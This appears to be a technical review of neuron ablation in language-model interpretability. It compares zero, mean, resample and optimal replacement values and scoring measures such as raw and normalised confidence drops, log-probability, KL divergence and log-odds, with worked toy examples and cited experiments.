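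Resampling depends on the reference dataset too. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on two tasks. In one, all prompts followed a single template about an event that began in one year and ended in another, so a random second prompt differed only in the event and the years. In the other, the prompts came from several templates, so a random second prompt could have an unrelated word at almost every position. Resampling did relatively little damage in the first task and much more in the second. Li and Janson attribute this to the mismatched words, which insert information that conflicts with the rest of the sentence.

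### Twelve neurons with almost constant activations

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities shows how much the results of zero and mean ablation can differ. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions with two options each, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", after three worked examples in the same format. The score was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter. He zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21 one at a time, selected the six with the largest effects, and added the next six according to the gradient estimate.

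Zeroing these 12 neurons did far more damage than zeroing random ones. The effect of zeroing any subset of them was almost exactly the sum of the individual effects. The same subsets also had large effects on rephrased versions of the questions. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even with the two options swapped. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%, close to the 27% on the original questions.

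He then replaced their activations with values from other capital questions.

| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Mean over other capital questions | about 0% |
| Value from a question with the same correct letter | about 0% |
| Value from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

The last two rows separate donor questions with the same answer from those with the other answer. If the neurons had carried the correct letter, values from a question with the other answer should have done damage even where values from a question with the same answer did not, but neither kind did any damage.

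The activations varied little between questions relative to their size, which explains the result. Their typical size was 2.53, but on a given question they typically differed from their mean over the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing moved them about 21 times as far as mean ablation did. If the damage grew in proportion to that distance, a 27% fall under zeroing would correspond to about 1.3% under mean ablation, which is close to what Yavuz measured.

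So the model's performance depends on these neurons being active, but their activity doesn't help distinguish one of these questions from another. Their constant output can't simply favour the letter A or the letter B, because then zeroing them would help on the questions where the other letter is correct. More likely, it strengthens the evidence from other units or helps the model handle this question format. Using a mean taken over general text as the replacement value might reveal such a role, because the neurons may be much less active there. Yavuz therefore limits his conclusion to the questions he tested.

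The selection method may have contributed. He chose neurons by their zero-ablation effects, which favours neurons with large constant activations. A search by mean ablation on the same questions would have missed them.

Yavuz's second experiment had the opposite outcome, although he again selected one group of neurons by zero ablation. It used his two-step questions, and the margin was the logit of the correct answer minus that of the intermediate answer (Scar minus Simba for the question about *The Lion King*). In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing 12 neurons selected for each question lowered the margin by 131%, and giving them values from a different question lowered it by 137%. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the intermediate answer. The confidence intervals are wide, from 88% to 289% for zeroing and from 72% to 270% for resampling, but these neurons were clearly sensitive to values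 from the wrong question. Random neurons had almost no effect in either experiment, so comparing with them would not have distinguished the two.

### Where the choice made less difference

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found closer agreement between zero and mean ablation for large groups of neurons. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they scored the neurons on 1,000 examples and selected those in the top 10% on at least half of the examples, which gave groups of hundreds to thousands of neurons. They then ablated each task's group, once with zeros and once with means, and measured accuracy on every task. The accuracy drops under the two replacement values had a correlation of 0.86 for groups chosen by an integrated-gradients method and 0.80 for groups chosen by RelP.

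The overall effect sizes were also similar. Li and Subramani measured how much further accuracy fell after ablating a task's own group than after ablating the same number of random neurons, as a share of the original accuracy. For the integrated-gradients groups, the average was 0.49 with either replacement value. For the RelP groups, it was 0.50 with zeros and 0.45 with means. The largest differences were in the two Llama models, where using means instead of zeros lowered the RelP figures from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36.

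Mean ablation also made the groups look more specific to their tasks. With zero as the replacement, ablating a task's own integrated-gradients group lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's group. With the mean, the difference was 36.1 points. The means came from altered versions of the tested task's prompts, so they would have preserved any constant activity that the task needs from neurons in other groups. This could explain why the gap grew.

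This agreement is weaker evidence about single neurons. A group of a thousand mixes neurons with large offsets and neurons with large variation, so their differences partly average out. The correlation also partly reflects that some tasks and models are easier to disrupt by any method. The two replacement values can still give opposite answers for a small group, as they did for Yavuz's 12 neurons.

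Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used zero throughout *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* because the results of mean ablation varied substantially more between models, which they considered less reliable. Reward models score a chatbot's possible responses according to what people are likely to prefer, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 of them, some to reward helpful responses, some harmless ones and some both, and then ablated the neurons they associated with each aim. Zeroing the harmlessness neurons lowered the harmless models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 percentage points.

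But they had selected the neurons with the highest average activation on text related to each aim. These neurons have a large μ, so zeroing them removes a large constant offset whether or not their activation distinguishes a good response from a bad one. The results may be more consistent under zeroing partly because that offset is present in every model. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because random neurons would usually have smaller offsets. Consistency between models is useful, but it doesn't settle which replacement value measures the neurons' contribution to judging responses.

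### Values that never occur in training

A long-standing objection to ablation is that it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the damage might reflect how the network handles unfamiliar activations rather than what the ablated unit normally does. Researchers first raised this problem for input features. If someone blanks out part of a photograph, the classifier may respond to the blank patch as well as to the missing content.

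For image inputs, one remedy is to draw a pixel's replacement from the values that are plausible given the pixels around it. Li and Janson argue that this approach makes little sense inside a network, because the activation of almost any neuron can be worked out from the other neurons in its layer. Drawing a value that fits the others would therefore return nearly the original activation and remove almost nothing. Any noticeably different value creates a combination that training almost never produced. In its strict form, the objection to unfamiliar combinations therefore applies to every replacement value and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

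Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the network would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may conflict with information from other units. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and two answers and depends entirely on one component. If ablation only deleted the component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If ablation replaces the component's value with its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1. The loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, is 0.69 for deletion and infinite for spoofing.

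This division is more lenient than the off-distribution objection in one respect, since an activation that never occurred in training does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original. It is stricter in another, because an ordinary value can still spoof. Suppose the neuron that is usually off detects French text. A zero then indicates that the text is not French, so zeroing the neuron on a French sentence inserts a false signal. A neutral value would give later layers no information about the language, but there may be no such value. If later layers treat every activation below 5 as "not French" and every higher one as "French", any constant will signal one or the other.

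Another remedy is to train the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat a zero as a sign that a unit is missing. Li and Janson consider zero ablation an accurate measure of deletion in such networks. But retraining an existing model with dropout produces a different model, so ablating its units doesn't explain the original. Dropout also leads networks to spread the same computation over many units, which makes it harder to trace a behaviour to any one of them.

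### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own solution is to search for the constant that does the least damage. If g(r) is the average loss when every input gets the replacement value r, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of r that minimises g(r)

The loss is the KL divergence between the intact network's predictions and the ablated network's. For an intact distribution p and an ablated distribution q, this is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all answers. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The search for a* starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent, with all the network's weights fixed.

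By definition, no constant gives a lower average loss than the optimal one. A random replacement that is independent of the input can't do better either, because its average loss is an average of g(r) over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. The damage from optimal ablation is therefore a lower bound on the damage from zero, mean and resample ablation. Li and Janson attribute any damage above this bound to spoofing, since the optimal constant removes just as much information about the input and does less harm.

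The toy network illustrates the bound. Replacing B with r while A stays at 2 makes the margin r on both inputs, so the ablated network has the same confidence on both. The average KL divergence is smallest when that confidence is 0.741, the average of the intact confidences 0.982 and 0.5, which corresponds to r = 1.05.

| Replacement for B | Average squared change in margin | Average KL divergence |
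|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8.0 | 0.302 |
| Mean, 2 | 4.0 | 0.253 |
| Activation on a random input | 8.0 | 0.482 |
| Optimal constant, 1.05 | 4.9 | 0.180 |

The mean is the best replacement value by squared change in margin, as the linear formula requires, but not by KL divergence. A replacement value is optimal only for a particular loss and a particular set of inputs.

Li and Janson measured the gain in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. If Mary and John visit a shop and Mary hands over an apple, the model names John as the recipient. The researchers ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. The average loss was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampled values and 0.0405 with means, but only 0.0035 with optimal constants. For the median component, the optimal loss was 11% of the zero-ablation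 loss and 33% of the mean-ablation loss. By their reasoning, most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to removing a component comes from the replacement value.

The gain may well be smaller for single neurons. In GPT-2 Small, an attention head outputs 64 numbers and an MLP layer outputs 768, and in this experiment Li and Janson optimised them separately for most token positions. Gradient descent therefore had many numbers to adjust, whereas a neuron that gets the same value at all positions has only one. That number is easy to find by trying a range of values, but doing so for every neuron multiplies the compute needed for a sweep by the number of values tried.

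Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may understate a component's importance if the optimised constant activates a mechanism that the intact network did not use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste capacity. Optimal ablation also ignores constant contributions. In the toy network, the optimal replacement for A is 2, its usual activation, so the measured loss is zero.

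Li and Janson also applied the method to circuits, the small parts of a model that are enough to perform a task. When they kept 1,000 connections and ablated the rest, the best circuit for the sentences about Mary and John had a 62% lower loss with optimal constants than with means. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for methods that locate circuits, later included optimal ablation among the options it compares.

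### Does each value ask its own question?

One response to these differences is that the correct replacement value depends on what the ablation is meant to test. Zero is appropriate for someone who plans to delete a neuron from a model and change nothing else, because the deleted neuron will contribute nothing. The mean is appropriate for someone who also plans to add the neuron's average contribution to the next bias. To find out whether a neuron distinguishes Paris from other capitals, a researcher can use the neuron's values from questions about other capitals.

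The objection is that importance scores then can't be compared. A neuron may rank first in one paper and near the bottom in another, even though both measurements are correct and both are called importance. Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 Small show the scale of the problem. They compared each ablation method's ranking of the 156 components with the ranking from a more targeted method, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

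Li and Janson argue that the main question is how well the model could have performed without the component. Only optimal ablation answers it, because any other constant adds avoidable damage. However, they concede that they have no entirely precise definition of importance and that there may be no rigorous way to prove that one measure is correct. Their question is also more useful for studying the information a neuron carries than for predicting what happens when the neuron is deleted. In the toy network, deleting A would lower the margin by 2 on every input, even though A's optimal-ablation loss is zero.

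Reporting both zero and mean ablation makes much of this disagreement interpretable. For a linear readout, the average squared effect of mean ablation is w²σ², the part that varies with the input. Subtracting this from the average squared effect of zero ablation leaves w²μ², the constant part. In the toy network, A has a varying part of 0 and a constant part of 4, while B has 4 of each. In a real network the split is only approximate, but it needs only one more forward pass per neuron and batch. It would have shown that Yavuz's 12 neurons make a large constant contribution that hardly varies between questions.

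## The raw confidence drop as a score

The raw confidence drop is

p − p′

where p is the intact network's probability for an answer and p′ is the probability of the same answer after ablation. If p is 0.90 and p′ is 0.84, the drop is 0.06, or 6 percentage points. It can't be larger than p, because p′ can't fall below 0, or smaller than p − 1, because p′ can't rise above 1. A negative value means that ablation made the answer more probable.

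The score is easy to read because it is in the same units as the probabilities a classifier outputs. Unlike the logit margin, it doesn't require the researcher to name an alternative answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) adds that probabilities make it easier to compare models, which often have different logit scales. A change of 2 logits may be large in one model and small in another.

A probability is most informative when the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues cite evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated on question answering. But that evidence concerns intact models, so answers that an ablated model gives a probability of 0.84 may not be correct 84% of the time.

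### How other measures differ

| Measure | Calculation | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence drop | p − p′ | How much less probable does the answer become? |
| Drop in accuracy | share of correct answers before, minus the share after | Does the network still give the right answers? |
| Drop in log-probability | ln p − ln p′ | By what factor does the answer's probability fall? |
| Rise in loss | drop in log-probability of the correct answer | Does the network predict the data less well? |
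| Fall in logit margin | m − m′ | Does the neuron favour this answer over a particular alternative? |
| KL divergence | sum of p × ln(p/p′) over all answers | Does the output change in any way? |

Accuracy changes only when the network's answer does. Zeroing neuron A on input 1 of the toy network lowers the confidence from 0.982 to 0.881 but leaves the answer correct, so accuracy does not change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that the fractional fall in the logit margin is a better measure of how well an intervention worked than a count of changed answers.

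The choice also depends on the stage of the research. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes exploratory experiments, which usually test components one at a time, from confirmatory ones, which test a proposed mechanism by changing many components together. Few neurons change an answer on their own, so an exploratory sweep needs a continuous score. Accuracy is more useful in a confirmatory test, where the ablation should be large enough to make the model fail.

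Some experiments report both kinds of measure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies the confidence a model states in its reply, which is different from p. It mean-ablates activations at selected token positions and records the change in logit difference and how often the first token of the stated confidence changes.

The drop in log-probability depends only on the ratio between the probabilities before and after ablation. A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and a fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001 both score 2.3, although the raw drops are 0.45 and 0.00009. This is useful for studying a correct answer that the model considers unlikely, but it can give a high score to a neuron whose effect no user would notice. The drop in log-probability equals the rise in loss if the chosen answer is the correct one, but the two can differ if it is the model's own top answer, which may be wrong.

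A logit margin depends only on the two answers it compares. Suppose a model gives Paris a logit of 5 and Rome and Lyon a logit of 2 each, and ablation raises Lyon to 5. The margin between Paris and Rome is still 3, but the probability of Paris falls from 0.91 to 0.49.

The raw drop can similarly miss changes among the other answers. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and ablation swaps the last two probabilities, the drop for the first answer is zero, while the KL divergence is 0.42. But KL divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a neuron that supports the correct answer from one that works against it.

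### The same effect at different levels of confidence

With two possible answers, the curve that turns the logit margin into a confidence is steep around a confidence of 0.5 and nearly flat near 0 and 1. The next table shows how a margin loss of 2 affects the other measures.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Raw drop | Drop in log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
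| 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
| 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 1.434 | 0.434 |
| 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 1.984 | 0.020 |

The raw drop therefore combines the neuron's effect with the model's confidence before ablation. An ablation that lowers the margin by 1 reduces a confidence of 0.5 by 0.231, while one that lowers the margin by 4 reduces a confidence of 0.9997 by only 0.018.

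This doesn't distort a ranking of neurons on a single input. The neurons all start from the same p, so the one with the lowest p′ has the largest drop in both probability and log-probability, and with two answers it has the largest drop in margin too. The distortion appears when a researcher averages over several inputs or compares neurons tested on different inputs. In an average, the inputs on which the model is unsure contribute the most. One proposed correction is to divide the drop by p, but a small drop from a high p remains small, as the first two rows of the table show.

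Log-probability is also only a partial solution. It is very sensitive to changes when the answer is unlikely, but as insensitive as the raw drop when the confidence is close to 1.

Saturation also makes it harder to detect neurons that work against the correct answer. When confidence starts at 0.982, ablating a helpful neuron and lowering the margin by 2 reduces confidence by 0.101, but ablating a harmful neuron and raising the margin by 2 increases it by only 0.016.

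Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a related problem at the other end of the scale. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences like the one about Mary and John, then altered each sentence to spoil the prediction. They restored the output of one attention head at a time to its value on the original sentence. Earlier work had identified two heads that work against the correct name. When the alteration replaced one name with the other, they could detect only one of these heads from the change in probability, but both from either the logit difference or the KL divergence. This is probably because the correct name already had a low probability after the alteration, so a harmful head could hardly lower it further.

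When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences with random noise instead, all three measures detected both heads, so probability doesn't always miss them. They still recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect harmful components. They restored attention heads rather than ablating neurons, but the shape of the softmax curve creates the same difficulty in both cases.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared probability with log-probability as scores for single neurons. They added a neuron's output to the residual stream at its own layer, applied the unembedding directly to the result and measured how much each score rose for the correct token. In Llama-7B, the neurons with the largest gains in probability were all in layers 23 to 31. Those with the largest gains in log-probability also included neurons from earlier layers,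 starting at layer 17.

To explain the difference, they moved in 60 equal steps from the model's initial representation to its final one. The log-probability of the correct token rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, and the probability over the last 20. A raw probability score therefore favours neurons that act late, when the correct token is already becoming likely.

They zeroed the ten highest-scoring neurons for each question. The average probability of the correct token fell from 21.5% to 10.0% when they chose neurons by probability, and to 9.2% when they chose them by log-probability, a small advantage for log-probability. The bias toward late layers should also be weaker in ordinary ablation, which measures the probability after all layers have run.

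### Signed and absolute averages

When a researcher ablates a neuron on many inputs, some drops may be positive and others negative. In the toy network, replacing B with its mean lowers the confidence by 0.101 on input 1 and raises it by 0.381 on input 2. The signed average is

(0.101 − 0.381)/2 = −0.140

and the average size, which ignores the signs, is

(0.101 + 0.381)/2 = 0.241

The signed average predicts how much more or less confident the model will be overall in the chosen answers if the neuron is permanently fixed at that value. The average size, ignoring sign, measures how much the output depends on the neuron.

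A positive signed average doesn't prove that the neuron supports the answer in general. Suppose the intact confidence is always 0.982, and ablation lowers the margin by 2 on half of the inputs and raises it by 2 on the other half. The average change in margin is zero. But confidence saturates near 1, so it falls by 0.101 on the first half and rises by only 0.016 on the second, which makes the average drop about 0.043.

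The average size has a different weakness because measurement noise doesn't cancel out. If a neuron has no effect and rounding produces normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the signed average approaches zero as the number of inputs grows, but the average size approaches 0.008. Researchers need to compare the average size with that from repeated runs of the intact model, or they may mistake noise for a small but reliable effect.

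Stolfo and colleagues measure a neuron's total effect as the average absolute change in loss. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) also ignores the sign. It zeroes a neuron and adds up the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of words that represent a concept, such as hate speech. This locates neurons that influence the concept, but a neuron that makes hateful words more likely can get the same score as one that makes them less likely. Anyone who wants to turn off the harmful neurons also needs the signed changes.

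### Changing confidence without changing the answer

A drop in confidence can also come from a neuron that doesn't favour any particular answer. Entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, are an example. Stolfo and colleagues found them in the final layer of LLaMA2 7B, and several other models have them too. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and higher when many answers share it.

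Entropy neurons change the spread of the residual stream's values but barely affect the logits directly. They have unusually large output weights, and in GPT-2 Small they write almost entirely to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the unembedding, subtracts the mean of the stream's values and divides by their standard deviation, so a larger spread shrinks every logit margin.

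Suppose a stream holds the four numbers 2, −2, u and −u. After normalisation, the first two become the logits of two answers, and the unembedding ignores the other two. The mean is always zero, so LayerNorm only divides by the standard deviation.

| u | Standard deviation | Logit margin | Confidence in the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0.780 |

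If one neuron supplies all of u = 4, zeroing it raises the confidence from 0.780 to 0.944. If instead the neuron contributes −4 and other components contribute 4, u is 0, and zeroing the neuron lowers the confidence from 0.944 to 0.780. This drop of 0.164 is larger than the drop from zeroing A on input 1 of the toy network, although A supports the correct answer and this neuron supports neither answer. The logit margin also falls, so using it as the score wouldn't distinguish the two neurons.

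To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron under two conditions. In one, LayerNorm recalculated its standard deviation as usual. In the other, they held the standard deviation at its intact value. The share that passes through LayerNorm is

1 − (effect with the standard deviation fixed)/(total effect)

For entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, so entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma must act largely through a different mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, 100 randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference between the two conditions.

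The strongest example in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 of the last layer. The researchers took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one, which makes the model very confident during the second copy. Whenever the neuron's activation exceeded its average from the first copy, they reduced it to that average. The entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. On naturally repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%. Doing the same to two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so neurons of this kind can raise or lower confidence.

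Lowering a model's confidence can improve its predictions. Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01. If a neuron changes these to 0.90 and 0.10, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11 when the top answer is correct, but falls from 4.6 to 2.3 when it is wrong. In ordinary text, neuron 2378 similarly made correct predictions slightly worse and limited the loss on confident mistakes. Ablating such a neuron gives a negative confidence drop for correct answers, which could make a useful neuron look harmful.

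### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this on GPT-2. They replaced the LayerNorm steps one after another with versions that divide by a fixed number, and continued training the model between replacements to let it adjust. They gave a second copy the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

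They then mean-ablated the same three neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, the entropy fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither measure changed noticeably. The three neurons still had large output weights and wrote mostly to directions that the unembedding ignores, but this no longer affected the scale of the logits.

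The copy that had extra training but kept LayerNorm showed a smaller effect than the original. The extra training therefore explains part of the weakening, but not why the effect disappeared completely in the model without LayerNorm. The result also varied with model size. In the original GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three entropy neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from its change in the smaller models.

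These neurons are only one influence on confidence. Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium became more confident without LayerNorm, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. In GPT-2 Small, ablating three entropy neurons in the copy with LayerNorm gave it the same entropy as the copy without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 2%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their further-trained versions largely shared the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons could not explain why the models' confidence differed.

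### Checking for lost knowledge

A large confidence drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has lost information about the answer. One check is whether the top answer changes. Another is to repeat the ablation with the final LayerNorm's standard deviation fixed at its value from the unablated run. If the drop disappears, the neuron was changing the scale of the logits rather than contributing evidence for the answer.

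The second check misses some neurons that regulate confidence. Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. One of these, in Pythia 410M, lowers the model's confidence by pushing its output towards the overall token frequencies in the training text. This neuron changes the logits directly, so its effect would remain with the LayerNorm scale fixed, even though it carries no information specific to the answer.

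Ablating a neuron may leave the top answer unchanged on ordinary text but change it in other settings. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines entropy neurons when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. It mean-ablates them and counts how often the model switches between an answer from the prompt and one from its training. A confidence score that tracks only the original answer would not show whether the new answer came from the prompt or from training.

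## The normalised confidence drop and the case for it

The normalised confidence drop is

(p − p′)/p

The normalised confidence drop is the raw drop divided by the intact confidence, so it gives the share of the original confidence that ablation removes. A fall from 0.90 to 0.84 scores 0.067, or 6.7%. A score of 1 means the answer has lost all its probability. The score is lowest when ablation makes the answer certain. It is then 1 − 1/p, where p is the intact confidence, which gives −0.11 when p is 0.9 but −99 when p is 0.01.

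The score is a rescaled version of the drop in log-probability. If d = ln p − ln p′, then p′/p = e^−d, so

(p − p′)/p = 1 − p′/p = 1 − e^−d

A log-probability drop of 0.1 gives a normalised drop of 0.095, a drop of 0.69 gives 0.5, and a drop of 2.3 gives 0.9. Because 1 − e^−d increases with d, the two scores rank individual measurements in the same order.

The average normalised drop and the average log-probability drop can still rank neurons differently, because the normalised drop can't exceed 1 and the log-probability drop has no upper limit. Suppose ablating one neuron divides the confidence by 100 on one input and changes nothing on another, while ablating a second neuron divides it by 4 on both. The first neuron has the larger average log-probability drop (2.30 against 1.39), but the second has the larger average normalised drop (0.75 against 0.495).

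### The argument for dividing by p

The case for the normalised drop rests on three claims:

1. Inputs and models start from different confidences, and a raw drop can't be larger than the confidence it starts from.
2. Two ablations that remove an equal share of the confidence have an equal effect.
3. Importance scores should be comparable across inputs and models.

If ablation lowers one confidence from 0.90 to 0.45 and another from 0.20 to 0.10, the raw drops are 0.45 and 0.10, while the normalised drop is 50% for both. According to these claims, the normalised drop is correct and the difference between the raw drops is an artefact, because ablation halved the confidence both times.

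Starting confidences differ, but not always by enough to matter. In an experiment that uses only inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9, dividing by p raises each score by at most 11%. Dividing by p also treats different causes of low confidence alike. A model may give its top answer a probability of 0.2 because it hasn't learned the answer, or because five continuations of the text are equally good.

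The claim about equal shares is the most doubtful of the three, because the share depends on which answer's probability the researcher measures. Suppose there are two answers and ablation lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.99 to 0.98. The normalised drop is about 1% for the correct answer but −100% for the wrong one, whose probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. The raw drop doesn't have this problem, because it is the same size for both answers (0.01 and −0.01).

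Measuring the drop as a share of the original probability makes sense when the task is to predict text, because equal shares then have equal effects on the loss. Halving the probability of the correct token adds 0.69 to the loss, whether that probability started at 0.8 or at 0.002. But the drop in log-probability is the more natural score for this purpose because, unlike the normalised drop, it sums across tokens to the total rise in loss.

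Whether scores should be comparable across inputs depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who wants to predict how much confidence a model will lose on average if someone deletes a neuron needs the mean of the raw drops. A researcher studying how a model recalls a list of facts may prefer each fact to count equally, including facts to which the model assigns low confidence.

Dividing by p doesn't make models fully comparable either. If ablation halves the logit margin from 2 to 1 in a model with two possible answers, confidence falls from 0.881 to 0.731, a normalised drop of 17%. In a second model with all logits twice as large, the margin falls from 4 to 2 and the normalised drop is 10%, although both models rank the answers identically before and after ablation. The division also doesn't correct for model size, because p doesn't depend on how many neurons contribute to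 it.

### When it changes a ranking

On a single input, normalising the drop doesn't change the ranking of neurons, because it divides every raw drop by the same p. With several inputs, the result depends on how the researcher averages. In the toy network, zeroing A lowers the confidence from 0.982 to 0.881 on input 1 and from 0.5 to 0.119 on input 2. Zeroing B lowers it to 0.5 on input 1 and leaves it unchanged on input 2.

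| Score over both inputs | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw drop | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Average normalised drop | 0.432 | 0.245 |
| Total raw drop divided by total confidence | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average fall in margin | 2 | 2 |

A and B tie on raw drop and on fall in margin, but A's average normalised drop is much larger. Normalising multiplies each raw drop by 1/p, which is about 1 on input 1 and 2 on input 2, so a loss of confidence on input 2, where only A acts, counts almost twice as much.

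Dividing the total drop by the total confidence restores the tie. The total confidence is the same for all neurons, so this version gives the same ranking as the average raw drop. It is still useful for comparing models. A paper that reports a "relative drop" should therefore state whether this is the average of the ratios or the ratio of the totals.

Dividing by the intact confidence can also reverse the ranking of two neurons, even when one has a clearly larger average raw drop. Suppose the intact confidence is 0.9 on one input and 0.1 on another. Ablating neuron C lowers the first to 0.7, ablating neuron D lowers the second to 0.02, and each leaves the other input's confidence unchanged. C has the larger average raw drop, 0.10 against 0.04, but D has the larger average normalised drop, 0.40 against 0.11.

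A reversal needs two conditions. Each neuron must have the larger drop on at least one input, and the starting confidences must vary enough. Let G be C's total lead in raw drop on the inputs where it is ahead, and L be D's total lead on the others. If C leads on the raw average, so that G is larger than L, dividing by p can put D ahead only if

G/L < (highest p)/(lowest p)

In this example G/L is 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 and the confidences differ by a factor of 9, so a reversal is possible. If all confidences lie between 0.9 and 1, their ratio is at most 1.11, and only neurons that were almost tied can change places. A researcher can therefore tell from the intact confidences alone whether the choice of score could matter much.

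### Unlikely answers, rising confidence and saturation

A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as a 50% loss, as does a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. In the first case, the model wasn't going to give that answer before or after the ablation, and a slight disturbance anywhere in the network could have halved such a small probability. If many inputs start with a confidence this low, they can dominate the average.

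The normalised drop gives more weight to a rise in confidence than to a fall between the same two values. A fall from 0.3 to 0.1 scores 67%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 scores −200%, because the change is divided by the starting value, which is smaller for the rise. In an average, one such rise cancels four drops of 50%. The drop in log-probability has the same size in both directions, 1.10 for the fall and −1.10 for the rise.

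When an answer's confidence p is close to 1, dividing by p makes almost no difference, so the normalised drop has the same problem with saturation as the raw drop. The following table adds two scores to the earlier example of a margin loss of 2 with two possible answers. The log-odds of an answer are ln(p/(1 − p)), which in this case equal its logit margin.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Raw drop | Normalised drop | Fall in log-odds |
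|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 2 |
| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.632 | 2 |
| 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.762 | 2 |
| 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.863 | 2 |

The slope of the softmax curve explains this pattern. If ablation lowers the margin by a small amount δ, the raw drop is about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p makes the raw drop small for unlikely answers, and 1 − p makes it small for nearly certain ones. Dividing by p removes only the first factor and leaves (1 − p)δ, so the normalised drop is most sensitive when the model's confidence p is close to zero. For small changes, dividing the raw drop by p(1 − p) instead would recover δ, the fall in log-odds.

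### Log-odds and the weight of evidence

Researchers who explain classifiers by removing input features faced the same choice before neuron ablation became common. In *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (2008), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko compared a classifier's probability for a class with its probability when one feature's value is unknown. They offered three ways to express the result:

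- The probability difference is p − p′.
- The information difference is log₂ p − log₂ p′.
- The weight of evidence is log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(p′/(1 − p′)).

If we ablate a neuron instead of treating a feature as missing, the probability difference is the raw confidence drop. The information difference, d, is the drop in log-probability, measured in bits. The normalised drop equals 1 − 2^(−d), so it depends only on d. The weight of evidence is the drop in log-odds. Zeroing A on input 1 of the toy network gives a probability difference of 0.101, an information difference of 0.157 bits and a weight of evidence of 2.89 bits.

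The name comes from Bayes' rule, by which a piece of evidence changes the log-odds of a hypothesis by a fixed amount, however probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Independent pieces of evidence therefore add up. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues later built a method for explaining a model's predictions on the same quantity, in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. This additivity suits a network whose neurons add their contributions to the logits, but it holds only approximately once later layers respond to the ablation.

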